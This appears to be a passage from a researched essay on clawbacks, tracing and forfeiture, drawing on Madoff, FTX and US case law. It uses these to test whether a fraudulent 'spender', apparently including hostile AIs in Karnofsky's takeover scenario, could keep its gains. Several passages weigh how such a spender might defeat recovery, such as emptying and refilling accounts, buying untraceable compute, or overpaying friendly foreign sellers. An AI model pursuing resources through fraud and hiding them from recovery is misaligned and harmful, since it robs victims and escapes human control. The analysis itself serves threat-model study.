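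A formula based on cash needs reliable cash records. Madoff's were good, though a spender who expected a lawsuit might keep worse ones. Deposits and withdrawals were the only accurate entries on his customers' statements, presumably because he could not have run the scheme without knowing how much money he had. One customer, Aaron Blecker, maintained that he had never received the money recorded on his statements as "PW", for profit withdrawal. Several hundred accounts had similar entries. After a trial in 2018, the bankruptcy court accepted the firm's records because Blecker had no credible evidence to contradict them, and he lost two appeals.

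### What an investor has to return

In the $100m example, the spender paid $10m to an early investor. Suppose the investor had put in $6m. His net equity is −$4m.

An innocent investor who deposited $6m with Madoff and withdrew $10m must return the $4m of profit. He gave value for the other $6m because that payment settled his claim to his deposit. He gave nothing for the profit, even if he believed it was real. If he had ignored signs of fraud, he would not have acted in good faith, and the trustee could demand the whole $10m.

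These amounts are the most the investor could owe, because the trustee can recover only withdrawals made within the look-back period. Suppose the scheme collapsed in December 2008, as Madoff's did, and the investor had withdrawn $5m in 2001, $2m in 2005 and $3m in 2007. The first $6m counts as the return of his deposit, which covers the 2001 withdrawal and half of the 2005 withdrawal. The rest is profit. The trustee could go back two years under the Bankruptcy Code, or six years under New York's fraudulent-transfer law as it then stood.

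| What the investor owes | Two-year limit | Six-year limit | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| If innocent | $3m | $4m | $4m |
| If not in good faith | $3m | $5m | $10m |

Picard's settlements vary along these lines. According to his Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026), a Bermuda fund called Alpha Prime agreed to return $76.45m, all it had received in the last two years. Thybo, another investor, paid 75% of the $62m it had withdrawn over six years, with a small adjustment. A Guernsey company paid back $28.96m, everything it had withdrawn in the last 90 days, the look-back period for payments that favour one creditor.

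### What the trustee has recovered

By 21 August 2026 Picard had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, about $15.485bn. Much of it came from feeder funds, which invested their own clients' money with Madoff.

| Source | Amount | Largest settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Jeffry Picower, an investor | $5bn | One settlement (2011) |
| Feeder funds and their managers | About $4.7bn | Tremont $1.025bn (2011), Kingate $860m (2019), Thema International $687m (2017) |
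| Other wealthy investors and their families | About $1.2bn | Carl Shapiro and others $550m (2010), Stanley Chais $261m (2016), Norman Levy $220m (2010), Katz and Wilpon $162m (2012) |
| Banks | About $1bn | JPMorgan $543m (2014), Union Bancaire Privée $470m (2011) |
| Internal Revenue Service | $326m | One settlement (2011) |

The remaining $3bn or so came from smaller settlements and other recoveries.

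Picower's estate supplied almost a third of the total. Without that money, Picard would have recovered about $10.5bn, roughly half of what the net losers are owed. The estate gave up about $7.2bn, part of it to Picard and the rest to the federal government. The bankruptcy court approved Picard's share in January 2011, but some of Madoff's other customers appealed, and he could not collect until the last deadline for appeals passed in July 2012.

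Not all of this is clawback in the strict sense. JPMorgan, Madoff's bank, paid $543m, of which only $325m settled claims over money it had received from him. The other $218m settled separate claims that Picard and a group of investors had brought against the bank under the general law.

In the tax settlement, the IRS returned $326m that Madoff's firm had paid it for the years 2002 to 2008. The firm had pretended to receive dividends on behalf of 126 foreign customers and sent the IRS the American tax it claimed to withhold from those dividends. The dividends did not exist, so no tax was due. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Miller*, a trustee relying on state fraudulent-transfer law would find it harder to recover the payments for the early years.

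#### How much the victims have received

At the end of March 2026, the net losers' accepted claims totaled $20.3bn, and Picard had paid 72.848% of each claim he had not already satisfied in full. Victims also receive advances of up to $500,000 per claim from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit membership body for American brokers that supports a fund for customers of failed brokers.

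The advances matter a great deal to smaller investors. Someone who lost $1.8m has received about $1.31m from Picard's distributions, and an advance covers the remaining $490,000. SIPC (2026) reported that 1,547 of the 2,291 accounts with accepted claims had received everything they were owed. The other 744 belong to larger investors. A customer who lost $20m has received about $14.6m from the distributions and at most $500,000 from SIPC.

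Claimants received most of the money in the first seven years. By December 2015 Picard had made six distributions, which together paid 57% of each claim. One of them, made after the Picower money arrived, paid 33.6%. The eleven distributions since then have added less than 16 percentage points in ten years. Picard has to hold back about $566m because the claims on one account are still in litigation.

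These percentages measure the return of deposits, without interest. As a share of the $64.8bn on the final statements, the recovery would be about 24%. That figure understates the recovery, since nobody lost $64.8bn in cash. But 72.848% somewhat overstates it, because a dollar paid out in 2026 is worth much less to a victim than a dollar deposited in, say, 1998.

Suppliers, employees, tax authorities and other creditors who were not customers have filed about $1.7bn in general claims against the firm. Picard has no money for them because customers are paid first.

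#### Money that goes round

The $15.485bn total also includes money that partly returns to the people who paid it. When a net loser gives back a withdrawal, the loss on the account grows, and the trustee may accept a larger claim.

Maxam, a feeder fund, had lost about $215m with Madoff, but it had also withdrawn $97.8m close enough to the collapse for Picard to pursue it. In 2013 Maxam agreed to return all of the withdrawn money. In exchange, Picard accepted a claim of more than $276m, which was the original loss plus a discounted amount for the money returned. At a payout rate of 72.848%, that claim brings in about $200m. Maxam recovered much more by settling than it gave up, because a customer cannot collect on a claim until it returns any fraudulent transfer it owes the estate.

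The Katz and Wilpon families, who owned the New York Mets baseball team, had some accounts that were net winners and others that were net losers. They assigned the losing accounts' claims to Picard, who kept the payouts until the families had covered the $162m they owed. By the time they finished in 2021, about $123m had come from those payouts and about $41m from cash instalments, including interest. The other victims were better off by the full amount, although Picard collected only part of it in cash.

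### The Justice Department's fund

The US Department of Justice's Madoff Victim Fund is a second source of compensation, separate from Picard's distributions. Its money came from government forfeitures, mainly from the government's own settlement with JPMorgan and from the Picower estate. The two programmes collected from some of the same parties, but each received its own share.

The Justice Department's fund also helped a much wider group. Picard repays only those who had an account at Madoff's firm. The courts confirmed between 2011 and 2013 that people who had invested through a feeder fund were that fund's customers, not Madoff's, so they had to hope the feeder fund would recover something. The Justice Department paid them directly.

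Insurance Journal reported that the fund's tenth and last distribution brought its payments to $4.3bn for 40,930 victims in 127 countries. These victims would have recovered an average of 93.71% of their proven losses by the time the fund closed in 2025. That average covers different victims and losses from Picard's 72.848%, so it is not a recovery rate for Madoff's fraud as a whole.

### What the courts put out of reach

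#### Older withdrawals

In December 2014 an appeals court rejected Picard's claims to most of what customers had withdrawn more than two years before the collapse. As Law360's *A Significant Expansion Of Section 546 In Madoff Ruling* (2015) explains, the court held in *Picard v. Ida Fishman Revocable Trust* that the safe harbour for securities payments protected the withdrawals even though Madoff had bought no securities. Madoff's customers had signed agreements for him to trade securities, and the court read the safe harbour broadly enough to cover payments connected with those agreements.

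That left Picard with the exception for deliberate fraud, which carries the two-year limit. The innocent investor in the example above would have to return $3m instead of $4m. If he had ignored warning signs, he would save $2m.

The ruling applied a safe harbour meant for real trades to Madoff's customers, although he had made no trades. This is partly defensible, because most of the customers did not know that. A retired couple who withdrew their supposed profits in 2003 and lived on them had as much reason to think the matter closed as anyone who had sold real shares. But the ruling gave the same protection to large investors who could easily have repaid the money, and net losers bore the cost.

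#### Recipients who should have asked questions

A customer who acted in good faith can keep withdrawals up to the amount he deposited, which can be far more than his profit. For a feeder fund that had deposited and withdrawn hundreds of millions, the question of good faith could therefore decide almost the whole claim.

Courts had long used a test called inquiry notice. A recipient fails it if he knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and a proper investigation would have uncovered the fraud. In 2014 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court replaced this with a test much more favourable to recipients, who would lose their defence only if they had known of the fraud or had deliberately avoided finding out. He also required Picard to set out evidence of such knowledge or avoidance in his complaint, before Picard could use the court's powers to obtain the recipient's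 documents. Rakoff reasoned that investors have no general duty to investigate their stockbroker.

His view has some merit, since an ordinary saver could hardly have checked how many options were trading in Chicago. But the inquiry notice test already depends on what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would do, and a large bank has people who understand options.

Picard could not appeal at once because Rakoff refused him permission. The bankruptcy court then spent years on other questions and denied his request for documents. He had no final judgment to appeal until 2019, when that court dismissed his case against Citibank. In August 2021, after the weaker rule had been in force for more than seven years, the appeals court restored inquiry notice and held that recipients must raise their good faith as a defence. The Supreme Court declined to hear Citibank's appeal in February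 2022.

#### Recipients abroad

Rakoff also ruled in 2014 that Picard could not use American law to recover money that one foreign recipient had passed to another. The bankruptcy court applied the ruling in 2016, dismissing about 70 suits and parts of about 20 more. The appeals court reversed the dismissals in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2020.

The foreign suits could then go ahead, but witnesses' memories had had several more years to fade. In 2026 Picard was still suing banks such as Citibank, Nomura and BNP Paribas for money they had received through feeder funds.

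#### The feeder funds' own claims

Three feeder funds based in the British Virgin Islands also tried to recover money from their former investors. Fairfield Sentry, the largest feeder fund, and two sister funds that invested through it claimed more than $6bn in about 300 American lawsuits. The Second Circuit's *In re Fairfield Sentry Ltd* (2025) sets out the history.

An investor who left one of these funds received the current value of his shares, which the fund's administrator, Citco, calculated from Madoff's statements. On paper, Fairfield Sentry had over $6bn with Madoff in October 2008, but its account contained nothing. Investors who sold their shares in time had therefore received real money for a worthless investment, while those who stayed bore the loss. The funds' liquidators wanted to spread the loss more evenly.

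The liquidators first lost under the funds' own rules. In 2014 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the British Virgin Islands, held that the funds were bound by the share prices Citco had certified, stressing the need for finality in securities transactions. The liquidators then argued in New York that Citco had privately worried about fraud for years and had issued the certificates in bad faith. The bankruptcy court dismissed nearly all their claims, but let them continue against investors who had allegedly known that the prices were false.

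In August 2025 the appeals court dismissed those claims as well, holding that the safe harbour applies to foreign transactions and blocks claims under foreign law. In October it declined to reconsider, according to Law360's *In Re: Fairfield Sentry Limited*. A year later the Supreme Court refused to take the case, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal*. The liquidators had spent some sixteen years on these suits.

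The liquidators can no longer recover money even from an investor who knew that the price was false, but Picard may be able to. He starts from Madoff's payments to the fund and follows the money to the investor. Madoff made those payments to keep a fraud going, so the safe harbour's exception for deliberate fraud can apply. The liquidators started from the funds' payments to investors, which the funds made believing Madoff's figures.

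### Why so much came back

Most of the people and funds that Picard pursued could pay. Picower's estate had billions of dollars, and the feeder funds, banks and wealthier families had large amounts of other property, so it did not matter much whether a recipient still had the money Madoff had sent. Even Hadassah, a charity that had invested with Madoff, returned $45m in 2011.

Much of the money was also still held as cash or investments. An investor who withdraws $50m usually banks or reinvests most of it, so he can repay the trustee without a great loss. By contrast, Picard and the government together received a little over $23m from the estates of Madoff's two sons and one son's widow, which they split equally.

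It was easy to find out whom to sue because Madoff's payments had gone to named customers and his books recorded the amounts. Paying small sums to thousands of strangers through several layers of companies would have made recovery harder, but it would not have kept his customers happy, which was the purpose of the payments. A spender whose purpose is something other than reassuring its investors has more freedom to hide the recipients.

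Being abroad gave recipients only limited protection. Picard has investigated or sued in 21 countries and territories outside the United States, and funds in Ireland, Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands have paid large settlements. Many of them had claims of their own on the estate, as Maxam did, and could not collect until they had settled. Others were regulated businesses that needed to keep dealing with American banks. Neither kind of pressure would work on a recipient who had no claim on the estate and did not need the American financial system.

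The other advantage was that Madoff's victims did not pay Picard's lawyers. By the end of March 2026 SIPC had paid $2.81bn in administrative expenses, about 18 cents for every dollar Picard had recovered. If that money had come out of the $15.378bn he had recovered, about $12.6bn would have been left. Most creditors have no such backer, so they have to judge whether the next lawsuit is likely to bring in more than it costs. A defendant who knows this can hold out for a low settlement.

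Picard could pursue a case for years because he did not have to pay for it out of what he recovered. In April 2022 he won a judgment of $16.88m against the Sage family and two of their businesses, after a trial on withdrawals made before the end of 2008. An appeals court upheld it in 2023, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2024. Meanwhile he sued individual members of the family for money that the businesses had passed on to them. He dropped one of these suits and settled another. In the third, the defendants lost their lawyer, spent months looking for a new one and then represented themselves. They also asked the district court to cancel the original judgment, and appealed when it refused. In April 2026 they and Picard were still disputing whether he could amend his complaint. A trustee who had to pay for all this out of a $17m judgment might well have given up or accepted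 far less.

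## Tracing money into what it bought

Most of the people Picard sued could pay what they owed, so he rarely had to ask what they had done with the money Madoff sent them. If a defendant has already spent most of its money, a court can still order it to repay $100m, but that order only makes the victims ordinary creditors, who share whatever is left with all the others. The victims do better if they can use tracing to show that their money paid for a particular asset, such as a building.

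Suppose a thief takes $50,000 from Clara and uses it to buy a car from an honest dealer. The dealer keeps the money, since he gave a car for it. But Clara can ask a court to treat the car as hers, because it replaced her money. If the thief swaps the car for a boat, she can claim the boat.

Tracing only identifies the property. Maitland Chambers' *Peter Shalson & Jean-Claude Mimran & Ors v Onofrio Russo & Ors* (2003), a summary of an English ruling, describes it as "neither a claim nor a remedy". Clara still has to ask the court for a remedy. With a constructive trust, the court treats the thief as holding the car on her behalf, so she gets the car itself. With an equitable lien, she gets a right to be paid a fixed sum out of the car's value, much as a bank does with a mortgaged house.

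Either remedy puts the victim ahead of the other creditors in a bankruptcy. Suppose a fraudster took $10m from one victim, owes $20m to other people and has $6m of his own. If he spent the $10m on land that is still worth $10m, the victim takes the land and the others share the $6m. If he spent it on parties, everyone shares the $6m at 20 cents on the dollar, and the victim gets $2m.

### Mixed accounts

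Money in a mixed account is harder to follow than a car, because nobody can say which dollars left first. American courts use the lowest intermediate balance rule, which the Tenth Circuit (2001) set out in a fraud case. They presume that the wrongdoer spends his own money before the victim's. Later deposits do not replace any of the victim's money that has been spent. The victim can therefore trace no more than the lowest balance the account has reached since the money went in.

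Suppose the mixed account in the $100m example holds $10m from the fraud and $10m that the spender earned honestly.

| Event | Balance | Victims' money still in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted and clean money mixed | $20m | $10m |
| Spender withdraws $16m | $4m | $4m |
| Spender deposits $9m of clean money | $13m | $4m |

The victims can claim $4m of the $13m as their own. The other $9m is still available to creditors in general. The victims can also try to trace the $6m that left the account into whatever it bought.

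The rule can be hard on honest people. In March 1996 Daniel Woods paid a Wisconsin car dealer, David Larson, $33,300 by cheque for a 1934 Chevrolet and wrote off $1,700 that Larson owed him for parts. Larson put the cheque into his business account and never delivered the car. He refunded Woods $34,700 in May but was in bankruptcy less than 90 days later, and his trustee demanded the refund back on the ground that it had favoured Woods over the other creditors. Woods replied that the money had been his all along.

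In *Kepler v. Woods* (1997), the US Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled against Woods because Larson had overdrawn the account in April. Once the balance had fallen to zero, none of Woods's money could be left in the account, so the refund must have come from later deposits. Woods had to hand over the $34,700.

A spender that knew the rule could empty an account for an afternoon and then refill it. This would work only if the money was spent on something that left nothing to trace, because the victims could follow money moved to another account.

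Poor records probably protect better, because the claimant has to prove each step. In a case before the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, a Catholic diocese had pooled the investments of several church bodies with its own. The judge accepted that the diocese held their money in trust, but the church bodies still lost because they could not trace it through the account.

The same limit can apply to things bought with money from a mixed account. In the Ninth Circuit's *Republic Supply Co. of California v. Richfield Oil Co* (1935), an oil company had misappropriated a second firm's funds and then acquired various properties. The lower court had capped the second firm's claim on those properties at the lowest balance between the misappropriation and each purchase. The second firm had an ordinary claim for the remaining $779,154, which it had not traced.

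Tracing also creates conflict between victims. In the Tenth Circuit's case, Foster had defrauded several people, and one of them, Kinzler, had traced the lost money into Foster's account. The bankruptcy trustee objected that this would put one victim ahead of others in the same position, and the appeals court agreed that the lower court should have considered this. The presumption is a fiction that courts adopted for fairness, so they should not use it where the result would be unfair (the opinion is on FindLaw). When a fraudster has put hundreds of people's money into one account, sharing the balance in proportion to their losses is usually fairer.

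### *Montanile* and fast spending

The US Supreme Court's *Montanile v. Board of Trustees* (2016) is probably the best support in case law for the objection. In December 2008 a drunk driver hit Robert Montanile's car and severely injured him. His employee health plan paid at least $121,044 for his treatment, and he agreed to repay it out of any money he recovered. He then settled for $500,000. His lawyers took $200,000 in fees and about $60,000 they had advanced him, leaving about $240,000, enough to repay the plan almost twice.

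Talks between Montanile and the plan's trustees broke down. His lawyer told them that he would release the money to Montanile unless they objected within 14 days. They did not reply and waited another six months before suing. Montanile argued that he had spent nearly all of the money by then.

The trustees sued under section 502(a)(3) of ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, which allows them only "appropriate equitable relief". The Supreme Court reads this as the remedies typically available in courts of equity before 1938, when federal courts still separated law and equity. Those remedies generally applied to specific property, so if Montanile had used the settlement to buy a car, the plan could have enforced its lien against the car. Food and travel leave no property for a lien to attach to, so spending the whole fund on them destroys the lien. The plan might then have a personal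 claim against Montanile's other property, but section 502(a)(3) does not provide that remedy because it is legal rather than equitable.

Eight justices agreed on the result, but they left open whether Montanile could keep the money. He had admitted to still having some of it, and nobody had established how much he had spent on untraceable items or whether he had mixed the rest with his own funds. They sent the case back to the trial court to find out. Mixing alone would not have protected him, because a lien survives it and the plan could then collect from the combined funds.

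The plan's trustees had warned that a ruling against them would lead people to spend their settlements as fast as they could. The majority replied that the trustees could have objected when the lawyer wrote to them, or sued at once. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, called the outcome "bizarre" because Montanile had promised to repay the plan and could avoid repaying it by quickly spending the money on things that nobody could trace. She blamed a 2002 ruling, which she thought had revived a division between law and equity that Congress had not intended to restore.

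Ginsburg seems right about the incentive. It is strange for a debt to depend on whether the debtor bought a car or a cruise. The majority's reply is a fair criticism of these trustees, who knew about the settlement and did nothing for months. But it doesn't help victims of an undiscovered fraud, the situation the objection describes, because they can't object to spending they don't know about.

But the ruling covers only one kind of remedy under one statute. Mann, in *Justices reaffirm limitations on ERISA plans right to recover medical-reimbursement costs*, thought it a strong candidate for the least groundbreaking case of that year. Victims of fraud can usually ask for a money judgment as well, and whoever took their money owes that sum however they spent it. The claimants in the English case that Maitland Chambers summarised asked for both. In criminal cases, American prosecutors can often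 take an offender's untainted property, known as substitute assets, to make up for what was spent.

When the money is dissipated, the victims therefore lose their priority over other creditors, but they are still owed the debt. The loss can be large, as in the example of the land and the parties, where priority was worth $8m out of $10m. If the spender has no other property, the money judgment is worthless.

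*Montanile* less clearly helps a spender that wants power, because meals and holidays also leave the spender with nothing useful. The objection works only if some purchases defeat tracing but still produce something valuable, such as electricity or rented computing used to train the spender's AI model.

Even there, the victims could argue that a lien reaches the model. The Supreme Court quoted a standard legal reference work under which a lien can reach property that is "in whole or in part" the product of the claimant's property, and a trained model might count as the product of the computing that went into it. But a judge might equally say that electricity does not become part of a model the way bricks become part of a house. If the victims lost that argument, they could still try to take the model as the spender's ordinary property to satisfy a money judgment.

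### Who gets the profit

A purchase sometimes turns out to be worth much more than the spender paid. The leading English authority on who gets the gain is *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a House of Lords decision.

About 220 people had paid a developer named Timothy Murphy for plots of land in the Algarve, in Portugal. He was meant to hold their money in trust until he used it for the development, but he misappropriated it, and most of it vanished. The buyers could trace £20,440 of it into the fourth and fifth annual premiums on his life insurance policy. After he killed himself in 1991, the policy paid out just over £1m for the benefit of his children.

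The children argued that the buyers could have at most a lien for the £20,440. The buyers wanted 40% of the payout, or about £400,000, because their money had paid two of the five premiums. The Court of Appeal sided with the children. The House of Lords reversed it by three votes to two, and one judge in the majority had changed his mind after reading a colleague's draft.

The majority held that the buyers owned part of what the policy paid because their money had bought part of the policy, whereas the children had given nothing for their share. Litigation Letter's *Tracing Money* describes the dispute as one about "hard-nosed property rights", which do not depend on whether a judge thinks the result fair. The result can seem unfair because £20,440 became £400,000 at the expense of a dead man's family, and neither the buyers nor the children had done anything wrong.

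The majority also let claimants choose between a share of the asset and a lien on it. Suppose someone buys shares with $3m of stolen money and $1m of their own. If the shares rise to $12m, the victims can take three quarters of them, worth $9m. If the shares fall to $2m, three quarters would be worth only $1.5m, so the victims do better with a lien for their $3m, which gives them the whole $2m.

This makes early investment less attractive to a spender. If the investment does well, the profit on the stolen part belongs to the victims, and if it does badly, they can take the spender's part too.

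### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with $8bn missing from its customers' accounts. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used their money to invest and to donate to politicians (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). He is now serving 25 years for fraud, and the bankruptcy administrators took over what he had bought.

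#### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's most successful purchase was a stake of about 13.5% in the AI company Anthropic, for which he paid $500m in late 2021. The administrators didn't need to trace it, because it already belonged to a company in the FTX group. In spring 2024 they arranged to sell most of the shares for $884m, including nearly $500m from a fund linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Bitcoinist and Binance reported that the last 15 million shares sold around the beginning of June at $30 each, for a total of just over $452m. Together the sales brought the estate about $1.34bn, nearly 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid.

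FTX's customers did not get this gain the way Murphy's buyers did. In January 2024 the judge, John Dorsey, ruled that each claim was worth what FTX had owed the customer on 11 November 2022, the day it filed for bankruptcy. Cryptocurrency prices were very low that day. A coin called Solana, for example, traded at $16, about 9% of its price in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

FTX's repayment plan of May 2024 offered 98% of its creditors, by number, about 118% of their claims, which were valued at 2022 prices. A customer who had kept 100 Solana coins at FTX had a claim of $1,600, so the plan would pay her about $1,890. The coins were worth nearly $18,000 in April 2024. If she could have shown that particular coins were hers, she could have argued for the coins themselves instead of their 2022 value, but FTX had mixed its customers' assets together.

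The gains from Anthropic's later growth went to the buyers of the estate's shares. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) values the same stake at $43.3bn at the close of Anthropic's first trading day, in November 2026. That figure is right only if each share the estate sold has since become ten shares. Grigera Naón's figure of $35bn, from a few days before the listing, is of the same order of magnitude.

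The administrators also sold a $200,000 stake in the software company Anysphere at cost, before SpaceX reportedly agreed to buy the company at a $60bn valuation. They sold at least 25 million Solana coins, which buyers could not resell for some time, at around $64 each. The price reached $293 in January 2025. Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling the Anthropic shares. With hindsight they sold much too early, but their job was to repay customers who had already waited well over a year, and a young AI company could have failed.

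Bankman-Fried ended up with none of the shares, so buying them early did not preserve his wealth. But Anthropic kept the $500m because it had given shares in exchange. If he had only wanted to help the company grow, the bankruptcy would not have defeated that aim.

#### Other recoveries

Some of the property was easy to identify. Sam Trabucco, a former co-chief executive of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, agreed in November 2024 to hand over a yacht he had bought for $2.51m and two San Francisco apartments he had bought for $8.7m. He also gave up claims of about $70m against FTX, according to Fortune (2024).

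Money that had gone to other people was harder to get back. Schwartz (2023) reported that FTX was trying to claw back billions of dollars from politicians, hedge funds and other cryptocurrency firms. FTX originally asked for nearly $4bn from one of those firms, the lender Genesis, but settled for $175m. Genesis, which was also bankrupt, dropped its own claims against FTX as part of the deal. There does not seem to be a published total for the political donations that were returned.

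#### The bitcoin-mining suit

In one of the largest claims, the trust that now collects money for FTX's creditors sued the bitcoin-mining company Genesis Digital Assets, its affiliates and its two founders for $1.15bn in September 2025. Alameda had paid this sum for shares in the company between August 2021 and April 2022, mostly with customers' deposits, according to the complaint described in Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion* (2025).

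The trust argued that the shares had been worth far less than Alameda paid. Genesis Digital had been mining in Kazakhstan, which had blackouts and a new tax on miners, and its accounts were unaudited. Even so, its valuation rose from $3.25bn in July 2021 to at least $8.3bn that November, an increase that one of its board members called "insane and off-market". The founders sold Alameda $550.9m of their personal shares.

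In January 2026 Genesis Digital asked the court to dismiss the case. It is a Cypriot company with headquarters in Dubai and no American offices, and it argued that it should not have to defend itself in Delaware (Bloomberg Tax's *Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Fights FTX Trust’s $1 Billion Suit* (2026)). On 15 June the trust dropped all its claims "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. Neither side's lawyers gave Bloomberg Law an explanation (*FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026)). Blank Rome, the law firm that defended one of the founders, counts the case as a victory. The trust may have doubted that an American court had power over the company, or that it could prove what the shares had been worth in 2021. In December 2025 the trust had also dropped a $50m suit against an African payments company, less than five months after filing it (Bloomberg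 Government's *FTX Trust Ends $50 Million Suit Against African Fintech Firm* (2025)).

In both the Anthropic and Genesis Digital purchases, Alameda paid for shares in a private company. The Anthropic shares were worth more than Alameda paid, and the estate already held them. With Genesis Digital, if the complaint was right, much of the value had gone to the sellers, and the estate could get it back only by winning a lawsuit against people and companies abroad. A spender trying to keep wealth from its creditors might therefore do better to overpay a friendly foreign seller than to buy something valuable at a fair price. But the seller would own the money, and the spender would have to rely on him to use it as the spender wished.

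## Forfeiture to the state

A government seeking forfeiture has to show that someone committed an offence and that the property is linked to it. Unlike a trustee or victim, it doesn't have to show that somebody owes it money or is holding its property, and nobody has to be bankrupt. If the government succeeds, it becomes the owner of the property.

In early English law, an ox that gored someone to death was forfeit to the Crown, which put its value towards religious and charitable purposes in the dead person's name. A traitor or felon lost all his land and goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023), modern American forfeiture draws partly on both practices but descends mainly from the customs laws, under which officials confiscated smugglers' ships and cargoes.

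### Cases against people and cases against things

Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence. The prosecutor must give notice of it in the indictment, win a conviction, and then show that the property is more likely than not connected to the crime. The court can take only the defendant's own interest in the property. Overturning the conviction on appeal also cancels the forfeiture.

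In civil forfeiture the government brings an *in rem* action, a suit against the property itself, as in *United States v. Approximately 81,454 Cans of Baby Formula*. The action doesn't require the owner's conviction and can proceed even after a jury has acquitted the owner. This makes it useful when the owner is dead, abroad or unknown, or cannot be convicted for some other reason.

Most civil forfeitures never reach a judge. An agency that seizes cash, or most other goods worth up to $500,000, generally has 60 days to notify anyone with an interest in the property. Those people then have about a month to file a claim, and if nobody does, the government keeps the property. Commentators quoted by the Congressional Research Service estimate that over 80% of federal civil forfeitures end this way. A data center would be too valuable for this procedure.

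Agencies can also profit from what they take. In a 1990 memo, the US Attorney General urged staff to increase forfeiture income because the Justice Department was short of its budget target. Congress passed a reform act in 2000 that requires the government to prove its case and gives innocent owners a defence in most civil forfeitures.

### What an offender forfeits

The main criminal provision is section 853 of title 21, which Congress wrote for drug offences. A separate statute lets prosecutors use section 853's procedures for any federal crime that carries forfeiture, including fraud.

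Under subsection (a) of *Criminal forfeitures* in the U.S. Code, a convicted person loses the proceeds of the crime and anything derived from them. He also loses any of his property that he used or meant to use to commit the crime or make it easier. Someone who ran a continuing criminal enterprise loses his stake in it and any rights that give him control over it. Property includes land, shares and legal claims, and one appeals court has held that it includes a doctor's licence to practise medicine.

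For ordinary fraud, prosecutors can generally take only the proceeds. If they also prove money laundering, they can take any property involved in the laundering, which may be worth much more. In one case, prosecutors first claimed $140,000 from a couple called the Kaleys over stolen goods. The claim grew to more than $2m when a grand jury added a charge of conspiring to launder money, apparently because the couple's home and a $500,000 credit line then counted as property involved in the laundering.

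The spender in the $100m example bought $40m of servers and buildings with the proceeds of fraud, so a court could order it to forfeit them. The money that went on gifts, the investor's payments and electricity bills is harder for the state to take, because it now belongs to other people.

### Relation back

Subsection (c) covers property that the offender has passed to someone else. Once a court orders forfeiture, the government's title to the tainted property dates from the offence, a rule lawyers call relation back. Suppose the spender commits the fraud in March, buys servers with the money in April and sells them in June, before anyone suspects the fraud. Three years later, a court convicts the spender and orders the servers forfeited. In law, the spender had no good title to sell in June, so the government can take the servers from the buyer.

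Someone who bought the servers from the offender can keep them if he proves, under 21 U.S.C. § 853(n), that he paid value and had no reasonable cause to believe they were subject to forfeiture. He usually has 30 days from the government's notice to file a petition, which a judge decides without a jury. A claimant can also win by showing that he already had a better right to the property than the offender when the crime took place. A supplier with an unpaid bill can't win on either ground, because he has a claim against the offender but owns no part of the servers.

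The objection depends on the money being spent before anyone recognizes the fraud, and relation back removes most of the advantage of that delay. It makes no difference that the spender sold the servers before anyone was suspicious. If the buyer knew about the fraud, paid nothing or ignored obvious signs, his title is no better than the spender's. If he was honest, he keeps the servers, but the government can pursue the sale proceeds instead because they derive from the fraud.

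Relation back also reaches further into the past than bankruptcy law, because it has no two-year or four-year limit. The spender gave $2m to a charity six years before going bankrupt, so the trustee had probably lost the right to recover it. Relation back could still reach the gift, since the charity is not a buyer, but the government must find the money or what was bought with it. A trustee can make the charity repay the value of a gift it has already spent, whereas forfeiture from someone who has committed no offence reaches only the tainted property itself. If the charity spent the $2m on salaries years ago, the government cannot use relation back to recover it from the charity.

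Forfeited property goes to the state, so victims depend on the government to pass it on. The Attorney General may return it to them, as the Justice Department did through its Madoff fund.

### The house on Buena Vista Avenue

The government has at times argued that relation back makes it the owner from the moment of the crime, before any court has ruled. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States v. 92 Buena Vista Avenue* (1993). In 1982, Joseph Brenna had given a woman about $240,000 to buy a house in Rumson, New Jersey, where she lived with her three children. Their relationship ended in 1987. Two years later, the government sued to forfeit the house, alleging that Brenna's money had come from selling drugs. She swore that she had known nothing about this.

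At the time, the civil statute protected any owner who did not know of the crime, even one who had not paid for the property. The government replied that she had never owned the house, because it had belonged to the United States from the moment it was bought with drug money.

Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that the government gets title only when a court orders forfeiture, and that only then does its title date back to the offence. Until the order, an owner can raise any defence the statute gives her. If title passed at the time of the offence, as the government argued, almost nobody could use the innocent-owner defence, because the proceeds of a crime don't exist until after the crime. A builder who had unknowingly worked for a drug dealer could have lost his wages.

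Stevens's reading of the timing seems right, but it meant that relatives who unknowingly received tainted money as a gift could keep it in a civil case. Congress closed this gap in 2000. Under the current U.S. Code, someone who acquires property after the offence can keep it only if they bought or sold something for value and had no reasonable cause to suspect that the property was subject to forfeiture. An exception covers a person's main home if they acquired it through marriage, divorce or inheritance, unless the home is traceable to criminal proceeds. The woman in Rumson would probably lose under today's rule if the government could prove where Brenna's money came from.

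The same provision denies the defence to a nominee, someone who holds property in name but does not control it. If the money was tainted, the human allies in Karnofsky's scenario could not save the hostile AIs' property by holding it in their own names.

### Substitute assets

When the tainted property is out of reach, subsection (p) lets the court take something else. The prosecutor must show that one of five things has happened because of something the defendant did or failed to do:

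- Nobody can find the property despite a diligent search.
- The defendant has transferred or sold it to someone else, or deposited it with them.
- It is beyond the court's jurisdiction.
- It has lost much of its value.
- It is mixed with other property and hard to separate.

The court must then order the defendant to forfeit other property, up to the value of the missing property, even if it has no connection to the crime.

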